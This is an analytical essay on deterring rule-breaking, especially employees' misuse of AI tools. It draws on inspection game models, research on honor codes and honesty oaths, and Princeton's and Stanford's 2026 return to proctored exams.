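The game also assumes that the employer can't commit to a rate of checking. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014), the inspector can, for instance by using a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. The inspector commits to the same rate it would use without commitment, but the other side now complies for as long as any inspections remain. At a rate of 5%, an employee is indifferent between complying and violating, so if the employer commits to a slightly higher rate and keeps it up even when it finds nothing, everyone complies.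 An employer could commit by letting software pick cases at random, or by hiring an outside auditor to check a fixed number of them. In von Stengel's game, though, violations begin once the inspections run out, so staff should not be able to tell when the year's audits are over.

Commitment can also support voluntary disclosure. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent who has to maintain compliance and admit lapses, and a principal who can verify this only through costly inspections. In the best arrangement without commitment, inspections follow a regular cycle and stop while the agent is paying a fine for a self-reported lapse. The agent's incentives are stronger if the principal commits to random inspections instead. Checks in this model give people a reason to disclose, whereas defenders of norms fear that checks discourage disclosure.

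The breach rate also depends on what the employer gains from a successful check. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume the inspector keeps the fine, so a heavier fine makes checking more profitable and reduces violations. Workplace penalties usually have the opposite effect, because a firm that dismisses someone must replace them. If that costs $100 per breach found, a successful check is worth $300 instead of $400, and breaches rise from 5% to 6.7%. Checks also prevent less harm when the damage is already done, as with an uploaded file. If a later check prevents only $100 of harm from repeat breaches, the breach rate settles at 20% even when every check succeeds.

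Automation helps the employer. If software cuts the cost of a check from $20 to $2 and the other original figures stay the same, breaches fall to 0.5%, though someone still has to read the alerts.

Ishikawa and Fontanari questioned the paradox itself by simulating 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. Crime nearly always died out when penalties were very heavy and, surprisingly, when they were barely larger than the gain from crime, but it often took over in between. These results depend on random fluctuations, which can eliminate a behavior permanently because nobody in the simulation tries anything a peer isn't already doing. A company that keeps hiring new people is unlikely to work this way.

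### The argument for checking AI at work

The case for checking employees' use of AI has four premises:

1. Some employees will break an AI rule if they gain from it and expect nobody to find out.
2. A few of these breaches do lasting harm.
3. Checks can find enough breaches to make breaking the rule a bad bet.
4. Checks secure more compliance than they destroy.

If all four hold, an employer should check how staff use AI and penalize the breaches it finds.

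Some employees do behave this way, but most mean well, and someone who doesn't realize that a search page contains AI isn't weighing penalties. Defenders of checking can reply that their argument requires only a minority of employees to be calculating. For everyone else, a check can work as a warning, as when software stops an upload and explains why. The objection does suggest a cheaper first step, which is to offer an approved tool nearly as good as the forbidden one. That might reduce the gain from breaking the rule from $100 to $20. With no inner cost, the employer then needs to check only 1% of cases if checks always work, and 4% if one in four does.

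Security officers' main argument for checking is the harm that a single leak can do. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, each with a one in a thousand chance of uploading a sensitive customer file in a given year. Norms that good would be a success in most areas of life, but if the employees act independently, the chance of at least one upload that year is 63%. The harm can also be lasting, since Community Bank's customers cannot change the dates of birth that were exposed when someone used the wrong application.

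Punishing someone after a data leak cannot recover the data, so penalties help only if they deter people beforehand. Most AI use carries no such risk, though, and a rare disaster doesn't justify reading everyone's drafts. The best approach is to check narrowly, by monitoring what leaves the company's systems rather than how people write.

The premise about finding breaches is the weakest. Employees can choose their tools, so watching laptops closely may move the same behavior to personal phones. Deterrence then depends on the chance of detection on the least visible device that is still convenient. If a check is certain to find a breach on a laptop but has a one in four chance of finding it on a phone, the required rate of checking rises from 5% to 20%. If the inconvenience of retyping a document on a phone halves the gain, the required rate falls to 10%. But checks may reveal almost nothing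 about whether an analyst's reasoning came from a chatbot, and no realistic amount of checking will deter much of that use.

False positives, in which a check flags someone who did not break the rule, weaken deterrence further. If checks wrongly flag a share *a* of the innocent people checked, complying also carries a risk of punishment, and deterrence depends on the difference between *d* and *a*. When checks reveal a quarter of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of compliant staff, the employer must check 25% of cases instead of the 20% needed without false positives, and it will punish some innocent people. Defenders of checking can answer that an employer should treat a flag as a reason to look further and punish only on good evidence.

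Another worry is that checks destroy employees' willingness to follow the rule. The table dealt with this for an employee who would break the rule without checks, but some employees follow it unprompted. An employee who would gain $50 by breaking the rule but feels an inner cost of $60 complies without checks. If checks cut that inner cost to $10, breaking the rule is worth $40, and the employer has to check 2% of cases to prevent it, or 8% if only one check in four works. An employer that checks only 1% turns this compliant employee into a rule-breaker. Hakimov and Kajackaite's players reacted in much the same way to checks that never came. Checking can therefore work despite a good deal of crowding out if the employer does enough of it, but too little checking may be worse than none.

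## Whether honor codes reduce cheating

An employer that relies on norms needs to know how well they work when hardly anyone is checking. Researchers have studied this longest at American colleges with honor codes, where students admit to much less cheating than students elsewhere, about half as much in the best-known comparison. It is less clear how much of the difference the codes cause. Experiments that test a pledge without the rest of the code mostly find smaller effects.

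### What students admit

Bowers was the first to find less cheating at colleges with honor codes, in a survey of 99 campuses published in 1964. To test his result, McCabe and Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 colleges and universities, 14 of which had codes, for *Academic dishonesty* (1993). Students at the code colleges admitted to less of all nine kinds of cheating compared, and the pattern held when McCabe and Treviño repeated the study about five years later.

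With Butterfield, they then looked at modified codes, which allow supervised exams. Their 2002 study of 21 colleges and universities linked these codes to less cheating as well. In his 2013 talk at Santa Clara University, Pavela said that McCabe had found less cheating under modified codes than under no code, but more than under traditional ones. Fuller codes may do more, but colleges designed modified codes for large campuses, where students know fewer of their classmates, so campus size might explain some of the difference.

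The most often quoted figures appear in *Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012). At colleges with traditional codes, 23% of students reported at least one incident of serious cheating on a test or exam in the past year, compared with 45% at colleges with no code. These numbers come from a short 2005 opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed, a news site about American universities, in which McCabe and Pavela, both supporters of honor codes, summarized McCabe's surveys.

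The fall from 45% to 23% is a 49% reduction, which is also near the top of the range McCabe found. Williams and colleagues cite his surveys of over 12,000 students on 48 campuses, in which colleges with codes had up to 50% less cheating on tests and a quarter to a third less on written assignments. The smaller figure for written assignments is probably more relevant to employers, because students on every campus write essays unsupervised, much as staff do most of their work.

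### Why the true effect is probably smaller

Barnard-Brak and Paton (2012), in *Experimental Design to Examine the Effectiveness of Honor Codes*, point out that almost all of this research is correlational and relies on students' accounts of the past, so it cannot show that codes cause the difference.

McCabe and Treviño's sample may overrepresent colleges whose honor codes were working. They began with 33 institutions that had attended a conference on honor systems at Princeton in 1988, and the 14 code colleges they studied were those that agreed to participate. A college whose code was failing had less reason to attend the conference or to let researchers survey its students.

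Students also choose their colleges. In his handbook chapter, McCabe wrote that codes seem to attract students who don't cheat, while students with strong pro-cheating attitudes seem to look for colleges without them. To illustrate how much sorting it would take to produce the whole gap, suppose that some students would never cheat anywhere, and that 60% of the others cheat on a test in a given year. If a quarter of a college's students would never cheat, its cheating rate is 45%. For a college to reach 23% through selection alone, 62% of its students would have to be students who would never cheat. That is a lot of sorting, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

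In a 2005 lecture at Notre Dame, McCabe said that his surveys probably understated cheating because students feared that someone was monitoring their answers online (Perry, 2005, *Research examines cheating*). That fear should be stronger where cheating can lead to expulsion, and students who had signed a pledge would also be admitting that they broke a promise. If the true rate were 45% everywhere and every cheater at colleges without codes admitted it, about half of the cheaters at code colleges would have to deny cheating to bring the reported rate down to 23%.

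But both explanations could contribute to the gap, and their effects multiply. Suppose that code colleges would have a fifth less cheating even without their codes, because of who enrolls, and that cheaters there are a fifth less likely to admit it. These two effects would reduce a reported rate of 45% to about 29%. The code itself would then explain only the fall from 29% to 23%, which means it cuts cheating by about a fifth rather than by half. Nobody has measured either effect, but neither assumption is extreme.

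The culture of a college may also have come before its code, since a college where students already frown on cheating will find it easier to adopt a code and keep it going. McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield themselves gave more credit to the culture around the codes than to the text.

### Following one campus over time

Comparing a college with its own past avoids some of these problems, since the college stays the same even though its students change. Duke had adopted its honor code much more recently than most of the code colleges in McCabe's 2005 national sample. According to Duke University (2018), its older students admitted to less dishonesty in 2005 than five years earlier, and their answers had moved closer to those at the established code colleges. They still reported seeing more cheating than students at those colleges, and more of them admitted to falsifying lab data.

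The change at Duke is some of the better evidence that honor codes have an effect. There was no closely matched college without a code to compare it with, but a general decline in cheating would not by itself explain why Duke came to resemble the other colleges with codes. However, students may only have learned what they were supposed to say.

Stanford Magazine's *Honor, Then and Now* (2012) compared three surveys that the university conducted under its honor code. The share of students who said they had seen cheating during an exam more than once rose from 11% in 1961 to 41% in 1976, and was 20% in 2003. The magazine warned that response rates and questionnaires varied, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, reports of repeated cheating nearly quadrupled in 15 years under the same code, which makes it hard to believe that a code largely determines how much students cheat.

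### Has cheating risen or fallen?

Comparing a campus before and after it adopts a code also requires knowing how cheating was changing elsewhere, and McCabe's own publications seem to conflict on this. In *Cheating in academic institutions* (2001), McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield wrote that some forms of cheating had "increased dramatically in the last 30 years". But in the handbook chapter, McCabe reported that, compared with Bowers's survey, students now admitted to less dishonesty in most of the areas he measured.

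Much of the conflict arises because some comparisons counted students who had cheated at all, while others counted particular kinds of cheating. Schulman's *Cheating Themselves* reports that slightly fewer students admitted to at least one violation in McCabe's 1990 survey than in Bowers's. Particular kinds of cheating, however, rose steeply over about the same period. Schulman also reports that 11% of students in 1963 and 49% in 1993 admitted to working together on an assignment when the professor had forbidden it. *The Impact of an Honor Code on Cheating in Online Courses* (LoSchiavo and Shatz, 2011) reports that copying from another student's exam doubled from 26% to 52% on nine campuses that both Bowers and McCabe surveyed. About as many students cheated as before, but they did so in more ways.

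The dates explain most of the remaining conflict. The 2001 review covers the 1990s and earlier, while most of the data in the chapter come from 2002 to 2013, so cheating may have risen until the 1990s and then fallen. Stanford's figures roughly follow this pattern. The fall is less certain than the rise, because the rise in exam copying was measured on the same nine campuses, while McCabe's later sample depended on which colleges chose to take part each year. He also switched from paper to online surveys during the project, and thought that students who feared being traced might admit to less. The conflict does not undermine the comparison between colleges with and without codes, as long as both groups answered the same survey in the same years.

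### What other students do

By 2005 McCabe had changed his mind about honor codes because of the strong link between students' cheating and their beliefs about their peers. According to Perry, he told the Notre Dame audience that he had once expected codes to "explain cheating on all campuses, but I was wrong". He now thought the main influence was a college's "cheating culture", meaning how students see cheating, how often it happens and how far they accept it.

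The statistics do not quite show that codes matter less than peers, because a code may work largely by convincing students that their classmates are honest. If so, an analysis that holds beliefs about classmates constant will miss much of the code's effect. Students who cheat also have a motive to believe that everyone does it, so some of the link between belief and behavior probably runs from behavior to belief. In the handbook chapter, McCabe still called codes one of the most effective ways to reduce cheating, but he had given up the idea that a college can adopt a code, leave it alone and expect results. He told the Notre Dame faculty that a code does no good unless someone explains to students why it matters on their campus, and that students under pressure may decide cheating is fine if they sense that the faculty don't support the code.

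McCabe, who enrolled at Princeton in the early 1960s, never saw anyone cheat on a test there. Of the roughly one hundred classmates he later asked, only one knew of even an attempt. He attributed this partly to the times, but he thought the main motive for many students, himself included, was fear of expulsion. He could not imagine explaining an expulsion to his father, a proud Princeton graduate. Traditional honor codes combine trust with one of the harshest penalties a college can impose, so surveys of colleges with these codes cannot prove that trust works, because they cannot separate its effect from that of the penalty.

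### Experiments with pledges

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to isolate its effect. *Does an Honor System Reduce Class-Room Cheating?* (Canning, 1956) tested the question experimentally eight years before Bowers published his survey. Most later experiments have tested only a pledge or a reminder, because researchers cannot randomly assign colleges a long-standing honor code tradition.

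LoSchiavo and Shatz gave introductory psychology students at Ohio University 14 short, unsupervised online quizzes and told them not to consult books or notes. In an initial group of 40, almost three-quarters admitted in an anonymous survey to breaking this rule at least once. The researchers then randomly assigned 84 students in a fully online course to sign an honor code in the first week or not. Of those who signed, 61.5% later admitted to cheating, compared with 50% of those who didn't. With so few students, this difference could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall in admitted cheating of about 10 percentage points to a rise of more than 30.

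LoSchiavo and Shatz repeated the experiment in a course that was about 80% face-to-face, this time assigning whole classes to sign or not sign because they could not assign students individually. Of the signers, 57.6% admitted to cheating, compared with 81.8% of non-signers. They think that students who meet their instructor in person feel more obliged to keep a promise. That is plausible, but only three classes signed and three did not, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. Signing may also have made students less willing to admit to cheating, which would exaggerate the benefit.

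Other researchers have avoided this last problem by detecting cheating instead of asking students about it. In *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Cutrell and colleagues (2015) looked for cheating on the final exam of a free online course for engineering students in India. They put the exam questions on a website that came up first when students searched for the text, and tracked who clicked for the answers. They found most of the cheating by checking for written answers copied from other students or the internet.

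In one experiment, researchers randomly divided about 400 students into three groups. One received no extra instructions. Another typed out a promise not to visit other websites or take help. The third read that the organizers might cancel their exam or account, or notify their college, if they did either, and then typed out that they understood these consequences. The cheating rates were 34.4% without instructions, 25.5% with the promise and 15.5% with the warning. Compared with no instructions, only the warning had a statistically significant effect. The difference between the promise and the warning was borderline significant.

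This result supports checking, but the students could not know how likely the organizers were to catch them, and the researchers punished nobody. They suspected that people would respond less to a warning the more often they saw it, and that students might cheat anyway where cheating is hard to detect. Hakimov and Kajackaite's players became less honest as they learned that no checks were coming, which suggests that this suspicion is right.

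In *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, Fendler, Yates and Godbey compared copying on a supervised finance exam between 102 students who signed the university's honor code on the answer sheet and 101 students in another room who took the exam without it. Neighboring students received versions that looked identical but had slightly different numbers, so the right answer to one was a wrong answer to the other. A student who keeps giving the same wrong answers as a neighbor has probably copied. The researchers flagged 17.6% of the signers and 23.8% of the others at 95% certainty, and 10 signers and 22 of the others at the strictest threshold.

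Two rooms are too few to support the claim in the paper's title. Students chose their own seats, so a few pairs of friends sitting together in one room could produce a difference like this. The method also flags some honest students. The researchers tested each pair of neighbors separately with a 5% error rate, and most students have two neighbors, so the test could wrongly flag up to a tenth of honest students. These errors affect both rooms about equally, so they make the comparison less precise without favoring either room, but they would be a serious problem if anyone used the method to punish students.

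Researchers also disagree about the results of a 2008 study by Konheim-Kalkstein, Stellmack and Shilkey, which compared classes with and without an honor code at a university that had no university-wide code. LoSchiavo and Shatz cite it as evidence that codes reduce cheating on exams, while Fendler and colleagues cite it among studies that found no difference in reported cheating, so it is weak evidence for either position.

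### Reminders just before a test

The most encouraging results for colleges come from China. EdCentral, an education research site, describes two randomized experiments that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. Second-year students at a university in eastern China took an unsupervised midterm quiz, and the researchers varied what the quiz booklets said. Bemusings' *Honor codes work...when students are reminded of them* adds that the researchers included questions that students could not answer without cheating, so a correct answer indicated cheating.

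Among students who received no reminder, 54.2% cheated. A description of the university's honesty policy that didn't mention penalties reduced this to 31.8%. Two real examples of what had happened to cheaters, including a student who was denied a degree, reduced it to 22.6%. The policy reminder is the strongest evidence here that a norm can work without a threat, since it reduced cheating by about two-fifths at almost no cost.

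In the second experiment, which the researchers preregistered (they published their plan before collecting data), every booklet mentioned the consequences of cheating. With only that message, 26.6% of students cheated. Also telling them that this was a "trust exam" made little difference, at 24.0%. Adding the policy brought the rate to 17.1%, and adding the real examples brought it to 15.6%. Students seem to have responded to information about the rules and the consequences of breaking them, but hardly at all to being told they were trusted. *Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, a field study of 296 students, tested similar messages and found more cheating in unsupervised classes than in a supervised one.

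Combining an honor code reminder with a warning may work best. Fendler and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Bing and colleagues found cheating in nearly half of the homework assignments from business students who received neither message, in about a quarter from those who received one, and in about an eighth from those who received both.

The table puts the pledge experiments beside the Chinese policy reminder and an experiment with future managers, described below.

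| Experiment | Cheated or lied without it | Cheated or lied with it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSchiavo and Shatz, online course | 50% | 61.5% | up 23% |
| LoSchiavo and Shatz, mostly face-to-face course | 81.8% | 57.6% | down 30% |
| Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, promise | 34.4% | 25.5% | down 26% |
| Fendler and colleagues, 95% certainty | 23.8% | 17.6% | down 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues, policy reminder | 54.2% | 31.8% | down 41% |
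| Future managers, oath | 56% | 41% | down 27% |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, but five of the six are in the same direction, and four are close to a quarter. The true average is probably lower, though, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

### Two famous results that failed

Some striking findings in research on honesty have not held up. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less when stating how many number puzzles they had solved than people who had recalled ten books from high school. Researchers widely cited this as evidence that a moral reminder alone makes people honest. *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 repetitions of the experiment with 4,674 participants. Those who recalled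 the Commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the others, whereas in the original study they had reported 1.45 fewer. The new difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The other result, reported by five researchers in 2012, was that people are more honest if they sign a statement of truthfulness at the top of a tax or insurance form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, failed to find the effect in five related experiments and then in a large, preregistered repetition of one of the originals. The insurance data in the 2012 paper also turned out to be fabricated. According to *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog in which researchers re-examine published data, nobody knows for sure who fabricated them. The journal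 has retracted the paper.

These failures remove two of the most cited reasons to think that a brief moral reminder has a large effect, and an employer should be wary of any consultant who still recommends either method. They don't show that pledges are useless. Recalling the Ten Commandments is not a pledge, and both groups in the signing experiments signed, so those experiments tested only the timing of the signature.

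### Larger tests of honesty oaths

The larger recent experiments, which mostly use online games, find that oaths modestly reduce dishonesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants reported the result of a private die roll or a similar guess, and could earn more by lying. Signing an honesty oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by 21%. If an oath had the same effect at colleges without an honor code, where 45% of students admit to serious test cheating, that figure would fall to about 39%. This would close 6 points of the 22-point gap between these colleges and those with traditional codes.

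They also tested what happens when a partner benefits from the lie. Participants with both an oath and such a partner were about as dishonest as those with neither. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found a somewhat larger effect of oaths but showed signs of publication bias. Field studies had found mixed support or none.

The wording of an oath seems to matter a good deal. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Zickfeld and a larger team tried 21 different oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by completing tasks, then declared their earnings, on which they owed 35% tax. They could understate the amount without risk. About a quarter did so, and almost a third of those declared nothing.

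Ten of the 21 oaths made people more honest. Most of the eleven that had no effect appealed to character ("I am an honest person") or vaguely to society. In the most effective oath, people promised to report their income from that particular task honestly, which reduced the share of tax lost from 21% to 11.6%. Typing out this oath worked better than ticking a box, and oaths in general worked slightly better when people took them just before declaring their income. The researchers think a specific promise leaves people less room to persuade themselves that what they are doing doesn't count as dishonest.

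*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested future managers, the participants who most resemble employees, in a game where they could gain by sending another player a false message. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when participants had the opportunity to sign a truth-telling oath, a drop just short of statistical significance. The oath more than halved selfish lies but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

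### What an employer can expect from a pledge

The experiments suggest that a pledge without institutional enforcement or support reduces dishonesty by between a tenth and a quarter. A specific pledge made just before people act can reduce it more, but a pledge can also have no effect, as in the fully online psychology course. For a complete honor code, a reduction of half is best treated as an upper limit. After selection and self-report are taken into account, a fifth to a third seems more likely, though no one has run the experiment that would settle the question. A complete code probably does better than a pledge alone, as Duke's progress suggests, because it changes what students expect of one another and attaches a real penalty to cheating.

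Most corporate AI policies use the weakest form of pledge. New employees tick a box to say that they have read the policy and will use AI responsibly, then hear nothing more about it for a year. This resembles the eleven oaths that failed. The evidence favors a short statement that employees must confirm at the point of use, such as "this file contains no client data" before an upload. The Upper Tribunal's new claim form uses this kind of pledge.

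Some of the findings should make employers less optimistic than colleges. Oaths reduced lying least when the lie benefited both sides, and an employee who uses a chatbot to finish a client's report sooner may well think everyone gains. Oaths also stopped working when people had a partner who benefited from the lie, as happens in a team that shares an unapproved shortcut. Employers do have one advantage, because the psychology students kept their promises better when they knew their instructor, and an employee who signs usually works with the person who asked for the signature.

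The usefulness of cutting violations by a quarter depends on the harm. The firm of 1,000 employees in the case for checking faced a 63% chance of at least one sensitive upload in a year. If a pledge prevented a quarter of these uploads, the chance would still be 53%. For everyday matters such as undeclared AI drafting, where an employer cares about how often violations happen, preventing a quarter of them with one well-chosen sentence is a large benefit for little effort.

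## Whether people report rule-breaking: Princeton and Stanford

When no teacher is in the exam room, the chance that a breach is detected depends on whether a classmate sees it and tells anyone. Princeton kept staff out of exam rooms from 1893, and Stanford did so from 1921. Both universities changed their rules in 2026, after concluding that students hardly ever reported one another.

### Why witnesses keep quiet

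Requiring students to report cheating seems to help. In *Dishonesty in academic environments*, McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (2001) studied what happens when colleges encourage or require students to report the cheating they see. Stronger requirements generally went with more reporting and less cheating, but a campus's overall culture of integrity mattered more. Students on a campus with a strong culture are also more likely to accept a duty to report, so the duty may explain only part of the difference.

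Many students say that they should report cheating but wouldn't. Those who stay silent rarely do so because they think cheating is fine. Some feel that policing classmates isn't their job, some fear the social consequences or don't want to ruin someone's degree, and some would rather talk to the person privately. Many don't know how to make a report or what would happen next. Students are more willing to report cheating that harms them, such as plagiarism of their own work.

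People are also more likely to report cheating when someone asks them. In an experiment by Yachison and colleagues (2018), 9% of students volunteered to the experimenter that a peer had cheated on an exam, but 63% said so when asked directly.

Princeton students were reluctant to report cheating long before smartphones. In 1977 the student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, polled 553 randomly chosen undergraduates. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Testing the Honor System*, 30% said without qualification that they would report a stranger, and 10% said they would definitely report a close friend. Neil Rudenstine, then dean of the college, thought the system could work if about half of witnesses came forward. His view was reasonable because several people may see the same breach. If three people see a student cheat and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance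 that at least one does is 88%. If each has a 30% chance, it is still 66%.

Christopher Shields, a member of the Honor Committee, the student panel that hears cases, blamed the penalties for witnesses' reluctance to report cheating. The committee could recommend only expulsion or a year's suspension, even for cheating on an unimportant quiz. Shields knew of witnesses who had kept quiet because they didn't want to be responsible for an expulsion, and he predicted that reports would double if the committee could recommend lighter penalties.

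The newspaper asked again in 1996, surveying 2,002 students. About 62% said they would report someone they didn't know well, but 60% would not report a close friend, and 92% would not report a mere suspicion, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996). The editors had in mind a recent case in which a student reported a classmate and the committee found the classmate responsible. At the retrial, an administrator questioned the accuser in a way that made her feel as if she were on trial herself, and the classmate was cleared.

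### Princeton puts staff back in the exam room

In the spring of 2026, Princeton's dean of the college, Michael Gordin, argued that relying on classmates to report cheating no longer worked. Students had to sign the pledge and report suspected violations to the Honor Committee, but they could report only what they noticed. Jarrett and Gordin explain that AI has made cheating easier, and small devices have made it much harder for classmates to see. Students can often spot someone copying from a neighbor, but the Honor Committee's chair, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*, described students switching to another window on a laptop, or using a phone under the desk or in the bathroom.

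Students who did notice were often afraid to put their names to a report. Gordin attributed this to social media, where their peers might shame them or publish their personal details. Many reports therefore came in anonymously, and the committee and the dean's staff struggled to follow up on them, even when a case had caused outrage on campus. The earlier polls suggest that social media better explains why students reported anonymously than why others did not report at all.

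Meanwhile, teachers had replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones because of AI, so more depended on exams that no staff were watching.

The faculty approved proctors on May 11, 2026, with one vote against, and the change took effect on July 1. Proctors watch but do not interfere. They note anything suspicious, report it to the Honor Committee and testify if called, and the committee weighs their evidence by the same standards as any other witness's. Students still sign the pledge, have to report one another and decide the cases. In the terms used earlier, Princeton has strengthened its means of discovery and left the rule and the penalties unchanged.

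An extra witness could help because many reports end without a finding of responsibility. The Princeton Honor Committee (2019) counted 118 reported violations between 2014 and 2019, of which 38 went to a hearing and 24 ended in a finding. Of 48 reports that a student had used a prohibited aid, the category closest to using a hidden phone, eight ended in a finding. Some of the other 40 students were presumably innocent, and Gordin expects proctors' testimony to clear students as well as convict them.

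Findings for unauthorized material on exams doubled from seven in 2015–20 to 14 in 2020–25, according to *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025). The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) also reports that AI cases are rising. Students admit to far more rule-breaking in surveys than these numbers reflect.

### What Princeton seniors admit

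The Daily Princetonian has surveyed each graduating class since 2022. That year, 36% of respondents said they had violated the Honor Code. The figure may be too high to compare with later ones. Some students may have counted failing to report a classmate, which also violates the code. The class had also studied through the pandemic, when Honor Code cases tripled, according to the newspaper.

The later figures, given in the table, come from The Daily Princetonian (2023, 2024, and *Academics*, 2026). Those for the class of 2025 come from Entrepreneur and WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*.

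| Graduating class | Admitted cheating | Knew of a violation and did not report it | Had reported someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25.4% | 33.6% | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 28.8% | 42% | 0% |
| 2025 | 29.9% | 44.6% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 24.8% | 46.8% | under 1% |

Admitted cheating was lower in 2026 than in 2022 or 2025, although professors and students had become more worried about it. The share of seniors who answered the survey also fell, from 41.4% in 2022 (516 of 1,247; The Daily Princetonian, 2022) to 38.3% in 2025 (501 of 1,308; The Daily Princetonian, 2025) and 31.9% in 2026 (476 of 1,491; Wadsworth, 2026). The newspaper's data team did not weight the 2026 answers to match the class. If cheaters became less willing to fill in the form, admitted cheating would fall without any change in behavior. Admitted cheating in 2026 was also almost the same as in 2023, so there has been no steady decline.

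Another reason is that many students may not count AI use as cheating. In 2026, 46% of engineering seniors and 27% of arts seniors said they had used ChatGPT or a similar model when it was banned, up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. In 2024, 15.2% of all respondents had used ChatGPT on an assignment where it was not allowed. Arts students make up about 72% of a typical class, so the overall figure for 2026 would be about 32%, well above the 24.8% who admitted to cheating. Some respondents must have used banned AI without saying that they had cheated. They may have reasoned that the Honor Code covers only classroom exams, since a separate committee handles other work, or they may have thought using AI was not dishonest. An employer that asks staff whether they have "broken the AI policy" will probably get a similar undercount, and would learn more by asking about particular acts, such as pasting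 a client's letter into a free chatbot.

In the 2026 survey at Princeton, nearly half of respondents had known about a violation and not reported it, and fewer than one in a hundred had ever reported anyone. This means that at most about 2% of students who knew of a violation reported a classmate even once in four years. If three people see a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 6%, compared with 88% at the rate Rudenstine had hoped for. The comparison with an exam room is rough, because some of this knowledge was probably rumor and some concerned coursework. Still, peer reporting at Princeton was providing very little deterrence.

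### Stanford drops the duty to report

Students wrote Stanford's Honor Code in 1921 (Stanford, 2023). They were expected to hold one another to it, and in return instructors agreed not to take "unusual or unreasonable precautions" against cheating, which ruled out proctors. Students reported two of the 136 violations the university recorded in 2018–19 and none of the 393 it recorded in 2020–21, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). The Stanford Daily's *Exam proctoring study starts this winter* says students also reported none in 2019–20.

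The rise to 393 violations came in a pandemic year and is poor evidence about exam rooms. More importantly, Stanford's staff must have found nearly all of these violations, though the code supposedly relied on students to report them. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor who helped review the code, said its whole basis was that students would "rat each other out", and that this had been broken for a long time.

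The 2026 article nevertheless states that students reported cheating peers "at a high rate". Both claims may be true in a sense, because Stanford's students were apparently willing to complain but not to make the kind of report that could start a case. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chairs Stanford's Academic Integrity Working Group, told the paper that students had come to her after exams, very upset about cheating they had seen. She could do nothing because they often didn't know the cheater's name or weren't comfortable acting as a witness.

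Stanford revised the code in 2023, lifting the ban on proctoring and ending students' obligation to report one another. The working group began a proctoring pilot with seven courses in spring 2024, and it had grown to 28 courses by April 2025, according to Stanford's *Faculty Senate hears report on proctoring pilot, academic integrity issues* (2025).

The pilot did not measure cheating. When the political scientist Michael Tomz asked how the group would measure its impact objectively, Poehlmann replied that reports had been too rare to give reliable statistics, so the group was analyzing surveys taken before and after exams. The results it presented a year later were participants' impressions. Instructors said that proctoring helped them assess what students had learned, made the standards clearer and reduced students' frustration, and one student called it "more of a fair level playing field".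 At least one instructor had asked to join because she was worried about AI, so the pilot may have attracted people who already favored supervision. It shows that proctoring is workable and that many participants liked it, but it can't show that anyone cheated less.

Poehlmann's main argument to the senate was that the old system placed "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. This argument did not depend on cheating rates. Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that the senate voted unanimously for proctoring on April 23, 2026. Since September 1, instructors have been free to proctor any in-person exam, but the decision is left to them and their departments (Stanford, 2026). The working group strongly recommends holding high-stakes tests in person with proctors,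 and having students switch off their phones and smart glasses and put them in a bag (Stanford, 2026). It strongly discourages remote proctoring.

The two universities have therefore responded differently to the same failure. Princeton requires proctors and still requires students to report cheating, while Stanford permits proctors and no longer asks students to report it. If researchers could measure cheating at both, the comparison would show whether requiring students to report does any good when almost none of them do.

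### Objections to proctors

A student government survey of 806 Princeton undergraduates found 50.1% in favor of proctors and 44.9% opposed (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Gordin's memo accurately described a majority who "would favor proctoring or are indifferent", but that wording makes the opposition sound smaller. Support for proctoring was much lower in 1977, when 93% preferred the honor system and 5% wanted supervision.

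Opponents mostly argue that supervision breaks an agreement in which students promised to be honest and the faculty promised to trust them. They see proctors as a sign to honest students that their word is no longer good enough. Randy Evans, a 1969 graduate who replied to Bonette's article, took the change to mean that Princeton expects its students to cheat and then lie about it. Oberlin College in Ohio also began allowing proctors in 2026. Charlie McLaughlin, a student there, told Fortune (2026) that this was a clear sign that the college didn't trust students to become adults with integrity, but conceded that they might not deserve that trust. In The Daily Princetonian's *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), Frank Strasburger argues that the kind of community students are willing to live in matters more than how they take exams.

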